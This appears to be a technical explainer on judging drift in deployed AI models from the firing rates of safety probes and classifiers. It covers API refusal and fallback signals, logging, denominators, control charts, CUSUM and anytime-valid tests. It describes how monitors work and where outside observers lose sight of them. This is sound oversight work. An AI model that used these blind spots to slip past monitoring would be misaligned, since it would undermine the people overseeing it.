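# Detecting model drift from the outputs of probes and monitoring controls, without access to the model's internals

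## What a firing rate is made of

Drift in a deployed AI system is a change over time in its users, the model, or the automatic checks around the model. The company that owns the model can look for drift directly in its own logs and in the model's internals. Most people who depend on the model cannot, but they can often find out how frequently one of the checks went off. They then have to decide how much they can conclude about the model when that rate changes.

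A control is a check that fires, meaning it flags, blocks or reroutes a request, when a request or response meets some criterion. Many controls are classifiers, programs that sort text into two categories, such as "asks for help with a cyberattack" and everything else. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. The firing rate is the number of times a control fires in a stated period, divided by a stated count of requests, sessions, tasks or users. Traffic is the population of inputs that reaches the system in that period, including who sends them and in what proportions.

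*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a parallel example from medicine. A clinic runs a program that marks chest X-rays likely to show pneumonia. For months it marks about 0.1% of patients, but in January it marks 5%. Nobody has changed the program, so the incoming X-rays must have changed. (The true share of patients with pneumonia may not be 5%, and could well be higher.) This inference holds only because the program stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the clinic rents the program from a company that may replace it overnight, and that every X-ray first passes through a second rented machine, which redraws the image. The jump would no longer show that the patients had changed. Anyone who monitors the controls on a commercial AI model from outside the company that runs it is in roughly the same position.

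### Who sees the firings

The owner runs both the model and the controls, and can in principle log every request, response, score and firing. A deployer is a business that builds a product on the model through an endpoint, the named address at which a provider serves the model. It knows what its own customers sent. If the provider returns a visible refusal, flag or notice of rerouting, the deployer can also count how many of its own requests caused a firing, but not how many of anyone else's did. An auditor or regulator may receive totals for the whole service without the underlying requests. A user sees what happens to one conversation at a time, and often cannot tell whether a control blocked a request or the model refused it.

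*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ran in shadow mode, as a trial alongside live traffic, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic. Both figures are firing rates for the same system over the same month, yet they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A deployer counting refusals could see only the smaller one, because the probe escalates an exchange without refusing it.

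### Three causes behind one number

Suppose a control reads the model's responses and should fire on working attack code. 2% of requests are about computer security, the model answers 30% of those with working attack code, and the control fires on half of those answers. If nothing else sets it off, its firing rate is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.30% of requests.

Suppose the rate rises to 0.45% the next month. Any one of three changes would be enough to produce exactly that rate. Security questions may have grown from 2% to 3% of requests. An update may have made the model more likely to write code, so that it now does so for 45% of those questions. Or the owner may have lowered the control's threshold, so that it now catches 75% of the code instead of 50%.

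A real system handles many kinds of input, so the full expression is a sum over all of them. For an input x and a response y:

rate = Σₓ P(x) × Σᵧ M(y | x) × C(x, y)

P(x) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt x. M(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get different ones. C(x, y) is the probability that the control fires on that pair, which is either 0 or 1 for a simple control with a fixed threshold.

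Someone who sees only the firing rate on the left-hand side can't tell which of the infinitely many combinations of factors on the right produced it. A million more requests would make the estimate of the rate more precise but wouldn't separate the factors. Holding a factor fixed does help, for instance by sending the same stored prompts every week so that P cannot change.

M covers everything between the prompt and the response, so a deployer who edits the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) changes M even though the model's weights stay the same. The factors can also affect each other. If an update makes the model decline more often, people will rephrase and try again, which changes the traffic.

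### What each kind of control can reveal

For a text classifier that reads only the prompt, C depends on x alone. The probabilities of the model's possible answers add up to one and drop out of the sum, which leaves Σₓ P(x) × C(x). In single-turn use, where each request is one prompt and one answer, replacing the model with an entirely different one would therefore not change the control's firing rate, given the same traffic. In longer conversations the rate can depend on the model, because by the fifth turn the text that reaches the classifier usually contains the model's earlier answers, or at least the user's reactions to them.

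The firing rate of a classifier that reads responses depends on all three factors. It can rise because the model has started to behave differently, but a rise also has the most possible explanations. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built reads both prompts and responses. It assesses the incoming prompt alone, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the prompt. A firing before the model has written anything can come only from the prompt, while a later one may reflect both the prompt and the response. An owner who logged when each firing occurred could separate the two cases, but a monthly total combines them.

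Text classifiers of this sort are normally separate from the model they guard. In Anthropic's system, the second-stage classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and the guarded model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so replacing Sonnet would leave the classifier unchanged. Probes lack this independence because of how they work.

A language model breaks a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) collect those numbers for every token at one layer in the middle of the model. They train a small classifier, or probe, on labelled harmful and harmless prompts to turn the numbers into a single score for each prompt. The probe they selected for most of their experiments averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average,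 so that the rest of a very long prompt does not dilute the score of a harmful passage. If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene. Their findings informed the probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

Another version used two thresholds. Low scores passed, high scores fired, and a large language model decided the cases in between. In tests, this version could send fewer than one prompt in ten to the large model and still miss fewer attacks than the large model did alone.

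Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only addition is a small classifier on top. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a medium-sized language model used as the monitor. An owner can therefore run a probe on all traffic and use the more compute-intensive classifier only on what the probe picks out.

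Reusing the activations makes the model part of C as well as M. Google's probes read only inputs, but their firing rate depends on the model, unlike that of a prompt-only classifier. An update changes the activations and therefore the scores, so an unchanged prompt can land on the other side of an unchanged threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, held the prompts, the probe and the threshold fixed and replaced only the model. In their largest case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

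*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run) mostly left probes accurate, while fine-tuning (further training) often made them less accurate. A probe's firing rate can therefore reveal a model change that a text classifier reading only prompts would miss, but a jump in that rate is not by itself evidence that the model's answers have changed.

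### Rare targets and false alarms

Epidemiologists split the same kind of rate in another way, which is handier when the question is how many of the firings are correct. Call the thing that the control exists to catch the target. Prevalence is the share of inputs that really are targets. Sensitivity is the probability that the control fires on a target, and specificity is the probability that it stays quiet on anything else. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the relation between them from the law of total probability:

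rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The first product is the rate of correct firings, and the second is the rate of false alarms. Suppose a control has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and its target occurs in 0.1% of requests. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are targets, and the control catches 900 of them. The other 999,000 are harmless, and the control fires on 1% of them, or 9,990. The firing rate is therefore 1.09%, and only about 8% of the firings are correct. This share is the positive predictive value, which is the first product divided by the whole rate, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. The table shows what happens when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

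| Case | Correct firings per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% |
| Prevalence doubles to 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 1.18% |
| Specificity falls to 0.985 | 900 | 14,985 | 1.59% |
| Sensitivity halves to 0.45 | 450 | 9,990 | 1.04% |

If twice as many people attempt what the control is meant to catch, the firing rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If specificity falls by half a point, which no single user would notice, the rate rises by half a point, to 1.59%. The target would have to become between six and seven times as common to raise the rate that much through prevalence alone. If the control loses half its sensitivity, the rate falls only slightly.

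The reason is easier to see with the terms rearranged:

rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

When prevalence is close to zero, the second part is also close to zero and the firing rate is just above 1 − specificity, so most firings are false alarms.

The same arithmetic explains why a benchmark result can be a poor guide to how a control performs in deployment. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Half the inputs in the test sets were high-stakes, so the probe would fire on 22% of them overall, and nearly all of those firings would be correct. If only one request in a thousand were high-stakes, a probe with the same sensitivity and specificity would fire on about 1.04% of requests, and roughly one firing in 24 would be correct.

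The formula treats specificity as a fixed property of the control, which is a generous assumption because specificity is an average over whatever harmless inputs arrive. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected fired on 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and on 6.71% of harmless prompts about security, such as a request to explain how a well-known past breach worked. If security questions made up 1% of the harmless traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.76%. If they made up 10%, it would be 1.30%. The rate would have risen by about 70% with no attacker involved and no change to the model or the probe.

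The gap can be even wider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which describes the predecessor of Anthropic's current system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. A rise in the formula's false-positive rate may therefore come from a change in traffic, such as the start of a university term, rather than from a worse control.

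The same threshold can produce different firing rates on different populations. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%.

Prevalence describes what users ask for when a control reads prompts, but when a control reads responses, prevalence is how common harmful responses are, which depends on both the users and the model. The epidemiologists' formula is correct in both cases, but its terms do not correspond one to one with traffic, model and control.

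The Rogan-Gladen estimator inverts the formula to estimate prevalence from the rate: (rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

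The standard error on that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence of nearly zero. By their variance formula, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study. Someone outside an AI company usually has even less information, with no validation study and no assurance that a specificity the company once published still holds for this month's traffic.

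### The standard names for these changes

Machine-learning researchers call changes of this kind dataset shift. The term applies to a classifier whose inputs each have a true label, here "target" or "not a target".

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability that any given input is a target stays the same. The influx of harmless security questions is an example. In label shift, targets become more or less common, but the mix of inputs among targets stays the same, and so does the mix among harmless inputs. A wave of people copying an attack prompt already in circulation would be close to label shift if the prompt was typical of earlier attacks.

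Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity under label shift. The second row of the table, where prevalence doubles and nothing else changes, relies on this assumption. They also prove that, under label shift, the firing rate of a classifier that does better or worse than chance changes if and only if prevalence does. This would justify using a firing rate as a gauge of misuse, but only while the mix of harmless inputs stays the same, and the chemistry and security figures suggest that ordinary traffic could easily change that mix.

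Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, the owner might widen its definition of a forbidden request, or attackers might start using an innocent phrase as cover for something else. If the control and the mix of texts people send don't change, the firing rate stays the same under concept drift, even though the share of firings that are correct changes.

All three terms come from work on a fixed classifier applied to data from the world, with no second model in between. For a control that reads a model's responses, an update to that model produces covariate shift, because the mix of responses changes even when users send the same inputs as before. Detecting covariate shift at such a control therefore doesn't establish whether the users or the model changed.

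## Collecting the counts from outside

A deployer has to calculate a control's firing rate from what the provider sends back. Responses usually indicate when a control fired, but they contain less information about which version of the model answered and almost none about which version of the control was running.

### What an API returns when a control fires

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the refusal signals for its recent Claude models. When a safety classifier declines a request, the API returns a success status code and sets `stop_reason` to "refusal", so a dashboard that counts only errors will miss all of these refusals. The `stop_details.category` field gives the policy area: cyber, bio, frontier_llm (help with building competing AI models), reasoning_extraction (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) or general_harms. It is null if the refusal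 fits none of these.

A deployer can also configure the API to rerun a declined request on a fallback model and return that model's answer. According to a billing guide from Anthropic, "refusal" then means that every model in the chain declined. A deployer who turns on fallback and keeps counting only refusals will probably see the rate fall sharply, even though the classifiers fire as often as before. The missing firings are recorded in a fallback block, which names both models and the category, and in a list called `usage.iterations`, which has an entry for every attempt.

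Later requests in the same conversation need to be counted separately. For about an hour after a fallback, the API tries to send them straight to the fallback model. The requested model's classifiers never check these requests, so they count as neither firings nor non-firings. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten requests each, and in ten of them the first message sets off a classifier on every request. Without fallback, if those ten users send all their requests, the deployer records 100 firings, or 1% of requests. With fallback, the deployer records ten, or 0.1%, even though the users, model and classifier are the same.

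It also helps to record whether the refusal came before or after the model began to write, since only a refusal that comes after can reflect the new response. Anthropic's list of attempts gives the number of output tokens for each, so a deployer can usually tell which happened. Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the reference for its Gemini models, describes one field that reports filtering of the prompt and others that report filtering of each candidate answer.

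OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists a `finish_reason` of "content_filter" for cases where a filter removed content, and a separate `refusal` field for refusals written by the model. In principle, this separates the filter's actions from the model's refusals, though a model can also decline in ordinary prose that neither field identifies as a refusal. The "content_filter" value does not include a category.

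The same OpenAI interface has an optional moderation feature, which returns flags and numerical scores for the input and the output. The deployer selects the moderation model, and its results may differ from those of OpenAI's own filters. The scores are especially useful because a deployer who stores them can apply the same threshold to every month. The response also names the moderation model. That name belongs in the log, because the one in OpenAI's example, "omni-moderation-latest", sounds like a label that will point to different models over time.

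### Switch notices and client logs

Chat app users see notices instead of fields. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the app shows a notice when it switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. Counting these notices undercounts firings because users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation, and because the app doesn't switch models when it blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so they may fire on text the user didn't type.

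A change in which clients display notices can look like a change in how often a control fires. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, only the latest alpha version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, with other clients to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Anyone counting notices that week would have seen a rise as more clients began displaying them. API request logs were the better source because they showed which model responded.

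A switch to another model doesn't necessarily mean that a control fired. *Feat: add model reroute notification*, a change to the open-source code of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, adds an event for rerouted requests and describes it as generic, so that it can also cover reasons such as capacity planning.

Organisations that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can export its logs to their own systems. The monitoring guide from Anthropic describes an `api_refusal` event that fires once per refusal and has a marker for refusals that a fallback model then retried. One turn can produce two such events, if the fallback model refuses as well. The event leaves out some of what the API returns:

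- The category appears only if the organisation has switched on a detailed-logging option.
- The log recognises four of the API's five categories, so a general_harms refusal looks like one with no category.
- Refusals that a fallback retried have no category at all.

The format of the log changes too. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached the name of an external tool server to more requests than it should have, and Anthropic warns that dashboards using that field show a step down after the upgrade. Claude Code has since stopped sending an event that recorded safety checks on tool calls. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that the checks themselves had stopped.

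Logs from one product don't cover the others. Cowork, another Anthropic product, has its own export, available only on Team and Enterprise plans.

### Version names and fingerprints

OpenAI lists some models under both a dated name ("gpt-5.5-2026-04-23") and an undated one ("gpt-5.5"). The dated name is better to request because it is meant to refer to a single release, while the undated name can move to a newer one. However, GPT-6 Astra is listed only under an undated name.

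The model name returned in a response is more useful than the name sent in the request. Google returns a `modelVersion` with each Gemini response, along with a timestamp. Anthropic's top-level `model` field gives the model that produced the answer, but the fallback block identifies the model that declined only by repeating the string the deployer sent.

A system fingerprint is a code for the configuration of the servers and software that a model runs on. If it changes, something behind the endpoint has changed, though the code doesn't show what. In 2025, xAI promised one with every response (*Fingerprint*). OpenAI has marked its own as deprecated and optional, and some responses lacked it even before that. In February 2024, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that the field was empty for GPT-4-0613 but not for two other models (*No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*).

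None of these codes identifies the control. Anthropic's refusal includes the category of the classifier that fired but no version number, and OpenAI's "content_filter" includes neither. The control's owner could therefore lower a threshold without changing any of the names in the deployer's log.

### Changelogs and published totals

Documentation fills part of this gap, but providers edit it in place. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covered only Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and six models by the autumn. To know which controls applied in June, an outsider needs a copy saved that month.

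Such copies can explain a step change in the counts that would otherwise look like model drift. According to Anthropic's help page, biology questions don't make Opus 5 fall back to another model, but they can with Opus 5.5, which has stricter biology classifiers. Opus 5.5 also has classifiers for work on frontier language models, which Opus 5 lacks. A deployer that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 changes the model and the controls on the same day, and will see fallbacks in its log in categories that had none before.

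Billing rules also provide some evidence about the controls. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in the bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction categories, where it says it measured few false positives as of September 2026. This suggests that false positives are more of a problem for the cyber and general_harms classifiers, but Anthropic gives no figures. It says the list of billed categories may change as it refines its safeguards, so an edit to the list would hint that the controls had changed.

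Published totals are useful only if they come with a denominator and the period they cover. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could mean requests, accounts or tokens and can't serve as a baseline. Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5 are more specific.

### A minimal log entry

The log needs one entry for every request, including the great majority on which nothing fired, because those supply the denominator.

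| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of the request, with time zone | Matching a step to an update or an announcement |
| Endpoint | The address and the model name requested | Keeping different services apart |
| Version string | The model name returned, any fingerprint, and the client version | Finding changes in the model or in the logging |
| Product surface | API, chat app, coding tool and so on | Fallback and notices work differently on each |
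| User group | Customer, plan or a hashed user ID | Seeing whether a few accounts cause a rise |
| Control category | The category as returned, including null | Separating one control from another |
| Fired | Yes, no, or never checked | The numerator, and which requests to leave out |
| Input | Everything the model read, where the law allows | Sending the same input again later |

For Anthropic's API, a request counts as "never checked" when the list of attempts has no entry for the requested model. If the list has that entry, and either the response is a refusal or a fallback model took over, the control fired.

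The input is the hardest field to keep. Prompts often contain personal or confidential material, and Claude Code redacts them from its logs by default. A deployer that isn't allowed to store prompts can store a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text, which still shows when the same prompt recurs. But a deployer that keeps only hashes can't rerun old prompts, which is the most direct way to check whether the model has changed. It could avoid this problem by writing a small set of prompts itself.

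### Choosing the denominator

The natural denominator is the number of chances the control had to fire. For a classifier that checks each prompt once, this is the number of requests, excluding those that went straight to a fallback model. The share of users who hit a control in a month instead measures how many people it affects, and the share of tasks it interrupts measures how much it disrupts a business.

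Per-request rates depend on how software divides up work. If a coding agent starts to use subagents (helper copies of the model that take on parts of a task), the same task may generate thirty requests instead of ten. If the number of firings stays the same, the rate per request falls by two-thirds, while the rate per task doesn't change.

Sessions have the opposite weakness, because a longer session is more likely to include a firing. If a control fires on each request independently with probability p, the chance of at least one firing in a session of n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this is about 1.0% for sessions of ten requests and 4.9% for sessions of fifty. If conversations lengthened from ten requests to fifty, the share of sessions with a firing would rise nearly fivefold even though p had not changed. The software also determines what counts as a session. In Claude Code,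 clearing the conversation starts a new session, and the session counter includes launches of a dashboard in which no conversation takes place.

Firings per token is a suitable rate for a control that rechecks a response as the model writes it, since a longer answer gives the control more chances to fire. But the model affects the token count. If an update makes answers twice as long and the number of firings stays the same, the rate halves. Different models also divide text into tokens differently. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, the same request comes to 535 input tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 412 for Claude Opus 4.8.

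The session formula's assumption that firings are independent is also generous, because firings cluster in particular accounts. OpenAI says that many recent risky-looking requests from an account can temporarily trigger additional safety checks on all of its requests, whatever their subject. One busy security researcher could noticeably change the rate per request but barely affect the rate per user.

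No fixed factor converts a per-request rate into a per-session rate, because the conversion depends on how many requests make up a session and how firings cluster, and both can change from month to month. If a provider reports firings on 0.5% of requests in spring and 3% of sessions in autumn, the two figures cannot form one series, and the apparent sixfold rise may not be real. Recomputing the spring figure per session requires the raw entries, so anyone who kept only the percentages has to start a new baseline.

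### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Even a denominator with a fixed definition can mislead when the population it counts changes. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan had paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many.

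The researchers collected the program's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 and lined them up by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They applied one alert threshold at all 24 hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Their denominator was the census, the number of patients in hospital.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
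| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first week after the first case, the number of alerts fell slightly, but the share of patients with alerts rose because the hospitals were emptying. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, that share rose from 9% to 21%, while alerts per day rose by 43% and the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

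The shrinking census can account for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points. In the most extreme case, none of the 3,525 absent patients would have raised an alert. All 953 of the original alerts would then remain, spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would be 14.4%. At least 410 alerts a day must therefore have another explanation.

Wong and colleagues say the share could have risen because elective surgeries were cancelled and the remaining patients were sicker. This is plausible, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died. They also say the program may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed. They did not evaluate its accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been correct warnings about very ill people, false alarms caused by COVID-19, or some of each.

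The common threshold means the rise can't have come from hospitals lowering their own alert thresholds, but it could have come from a change in how the vendor's program calculated its scores. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals but not consistently at the smaller ones, which fits a change in patients somewhat better than a single software update, though small hospitals also have noisier numbers. Running patient records from November through the program again in April and comparing the scores would have shown directly whether the scoring had changed. The study reports no such test, and a hospital that depends on a vendor's proprietary program may have no way to run one.

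## Telling a real change from noise

A firing rate varies from day to day even when the traffic, the model and the control all stay the same. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of setting off a control, and a deployer sends 10,000 requests a day. The control will fire 100 times a day on average, but 92 firings on Monday and 109 on Tuesday would be normal. Looking for the cause of a change makes sense only when chance is unlikely to explain it.

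### Control charts

The standard error of a proportion is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true rate. For a true rate p and n independent requests, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, this is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.10 percentage points.

A control chart (a term from manufacturing, unrelated to AI controls) plots each day's rate around a centre line at the baseline rate. For proportions, the limits are three standard errors above and below that line, as in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*. In the example, the limits are 0.70% and 1.30%. Three is used because 99.7% of sample proportions fall within three standard deviations of the mean, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario. If nothing changes, a daily chart therefore crosses a limit about once a year.

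The 99.7% figure comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare events. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a control that checks 1,000 requests a day would fire once every two days on average. The chart's upper limit would be 2.6 firings a day, so three in one day would raise an alarm. Three or more would occur by chance on about 1.4% of days, roughly ten times as often as under a normal distribution. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could never show that the control had stopped working. Counting by the month raises the expected count to 15 and largely solves both problems, but the deployer may then wait weeks for an alarm.

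### How many requests a comparison needs

A deployer often wants to compare two periods, such as the month before a model update and the month after. The number of independent requests it needs in each period is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new rate the deployer wants to detect. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the probability of declaring a change when there was none. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real change from p₀ to p₁. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.960 and z₂ is 0.842.

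Telling 1.0% from 1.2% takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.011856) / 0.002², or about 42,700 requests in each period. A deployer with only 10,000 in each would miss this change nearly three times out of four, so finding no significant difference would not show that the rate is stable.

### Requests from the same user

The formula assumes that the outcomes of different requests are independent, but firings cluster in particular accounts and conversations. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat the use of a language model as a dependent process, because users adapt to earlier answers, which shape later prompts.

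Statisticians measure this kind of clustering by the correlation between two requests from the same user. If the overall firing rate is 1% and one of a user's requests has fired, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that another of that user's requests fires to 10.9% (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99).

If every user sends m requests with correlation ρ, the variance of the rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent requests, and the required sample grows by the same factor. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

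| Change to detect | Independent requests per period | With 20 requests per user and correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 6,700 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 22,500 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 42,700 | 124,000 |
| 0.05% to 0.06% | 863,000 | 2,500,000 |

Clustering also makes control charts misleading. It increases the standard error by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7, so limits set at three standard errors without accounting for clustering are actually at 1.76. An unchanged series would then cross them on about 8% of days, or about once every two weeks instead of once a year.

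Real users also differ greatly in how many requests they send. Suppose 99 users send 10 requests each and one sends 1,010. The average is still 20 and the correlation is still 0.1, but the variance of the rate is now 52 times as large as it would be for independent requests, because one user sends just over half of the total.

A deployer that logs user IDs can estimate the true standard error by resampling. It draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's requests together, recomputes the rate, and repeats this a thousand times. The standard deviation of those thousand rates is the estimate. An auditor who has only totals can't do this and has to estimate the noise from how much the rate moved between uneventful weeks.

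### Adding up small deviations

An ordinary control chart evaluates each day's result separately, so a week of slightly high days may never cross a limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart accumulates evidence across days. Each point on it uses all the samples up to that time, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*.

The version for yes/no outcomes, the Bernoulli CUSUM, had its first major field application in surgery, where it tracked whether a surgeon's mortality rate had moved away from an acceptable baseline, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, give the formula:

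Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ)

S starts at zero. Wₙ is the logarithm of the ratio of the nth outcome's probability at the raised rate p₁ to its probability at the baseline rate p₀. It equals ln(p₁/p₀) for a firing and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a non-firing. The chart raises an alarm when S crosses a limit h.

In this example, the baseline rate is 1%, the raised rate is 2% and the limit is 3. Each firing adds ln 2, or 0.693, and each request without a firing subtracts 0.01015. The table shows an invented series in which the control fires eight times.

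| Request that fired | Requests without a firing since the last one | S just before | S just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 190 | 39 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 290 | 99 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 310 | 19 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 340 | 29 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 350 | 9 | 1.50 | 2.19 |
| 390 | 39 | 1.80 | 2.49 |
| 405 | 14 | 2.35 | 3.04 |

The chart raises an alarm at request 405. No single gap between firings is unusual, but after request 290 the firings come too close together for S to return to zero. The last time S was zero, just before request 290, is a rough estimate of when the rate changed.

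The rule that S can't fall below zero keeps a long quiet period from building up a large negative total, which a later rise would have to cancel before the chart could react. To detect a fall in the rate, the deployer needs a second CUSUM with p₁ below p₀. Running both is worthwhile because a control that has lost sensitivity fires less often.

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With a limit of 3, the chart gives a false alarm roughly every 6,500 requests while the rate stays at 1%, and takes roughly 580 requests to detect a rise to 2%. With a limit of 5, false alarms are nearly nine times as rare, at one in about 57,000 requests, while the delay less than doubles, to about 1,080. At 10,000 requests a day, that is still a false alarm about every six days. A limit of about 9 would reduce this to around one a year and detect the doubling after about 2,100 requests,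 or five hours of traffic.

These figures are for independent requests, and false alarms are more frequent when requests are clustered. A deployer can check its limit by running the chart on logs resampled from a quiet period, keeping each user's requests together and in order. Gomon and colleagues describe two common ways to set the limit for hospitals. An analyst can fix the average time to a false alarm, such as five years, or the share of well-performing hospitals that the chart wrongly flags within five years.

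A CUSUM usually detects small changes faster than an ordinary chart. Suppose the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2% at 10,000 requests a day. An ordinary daily chart has roughly a one in five chance of crossing its upper limit each day, so it takes about five days on average to detect the rise. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 1.2%, with about as many false alarms, takes about three.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

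A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. People who watch dashboards test repeatedly, which raises that chance. If a deployer ran an independent test on new data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Rerunning one test as data accumulates raises the chance more slowly, because successive tests share data, but with enough repeats it will eventually give a false alarm.

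Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a thousand series of up to a thousand yes/no observations, with the permitted error rate set at 10%. The standard method's error rate stayed near 10% when they checked the result once, but quickly exceeded it when they recomputed the result as data arrived.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in a more realistic setting, a stream of scores from an AI model that grades answers. After every new score, Li reran a common test that compares a recent window of scores with the baseline. Among streams in which nothing changed, the test gave false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring gave false alarms on 3%.

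One way to correct for repeated looks at the data is to divide the permitted error among them, for example by allowing half of it for the first look, a quarter for the second and so on. This is valid, but it doesn't account for each look reusing most of the data from the last. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that such corrections give looser bounds than a method built for sequential data, and under the halving rule the bounds don't tighten as data accumulate.

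### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop the test. Such a test works like a bet in which a deployer starts with one unit of play money and bets that the control's firing rate is above 1%. Each firing doubles the money, and each request without a firing multiplies it by 0.9899. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 ≈ 1, and the probability that the money ever grows to 20 units is at most one in 20.

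The deployer can therefore check the running total of money after every request and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the rate never exceeds 1%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test. Statisticians call this running total an e-process. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines it as a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 at any stopping time. The alarm threshold is 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

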